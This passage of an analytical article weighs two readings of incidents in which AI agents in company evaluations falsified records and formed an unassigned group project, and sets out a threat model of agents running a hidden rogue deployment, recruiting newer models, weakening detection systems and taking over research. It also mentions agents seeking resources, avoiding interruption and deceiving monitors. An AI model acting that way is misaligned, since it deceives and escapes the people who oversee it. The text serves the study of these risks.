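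Cotra expects leading agents to be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months of the August assessment, and thinks another jump of the same size could give them the motive to do so. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gain control of the company's research as people delegated more of it. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but they were working on ways to falsify records that people also read. A later group could use the same skills against human investigators without leaving an obvious warning.

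The opposing interpretation is that these agents failed while pursuing their assigned tasks and had no aims of their own. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and called their actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents that a model was pursuing its own goal, and AISI says its agents acted to complete the task they had been set. These organisations ran the tests that went wrong, so they have some interest in a reassuring explanation. But METR found no power seeking in ordinary use, which independently supports this interpretation, and the records of the OpenAI agents contain frequent discussion of scores, which is also consistent with it.

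The OpenAI agents that gave up their own chances of a passing score to inform the group fit this reading less well, since an agent devoted only to its own task would not do that. Their behavior suggests that agents can adopt a shared project that no person assigned. It is not evidence of a wish for power or survival, because the group was still trying to pass the benchmark.

The contrary reading better explains what the agents wanted in July, but it is less reassuring about what comes next. Even an agent with no goal of its own may seek resources, avoid interruption or deceive a monitor, because all three can help with an ordinary task, as OpenAI had noted on a small scale with o1 in 2024. Cotra's argument is weaker on the path from a hidden deployment to a takeover, which requires agents to keep a common purpose for months and across new generations of models while people try to correct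 them. The July group lasted days, quarrelled over shared tools and lost its main coordinators when their runs ended.

The best way to decide between the readings would be to observe how such agents behave when the task no longer gives them a reason to continue, or when success would require much greater harm. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover this. They also could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away.
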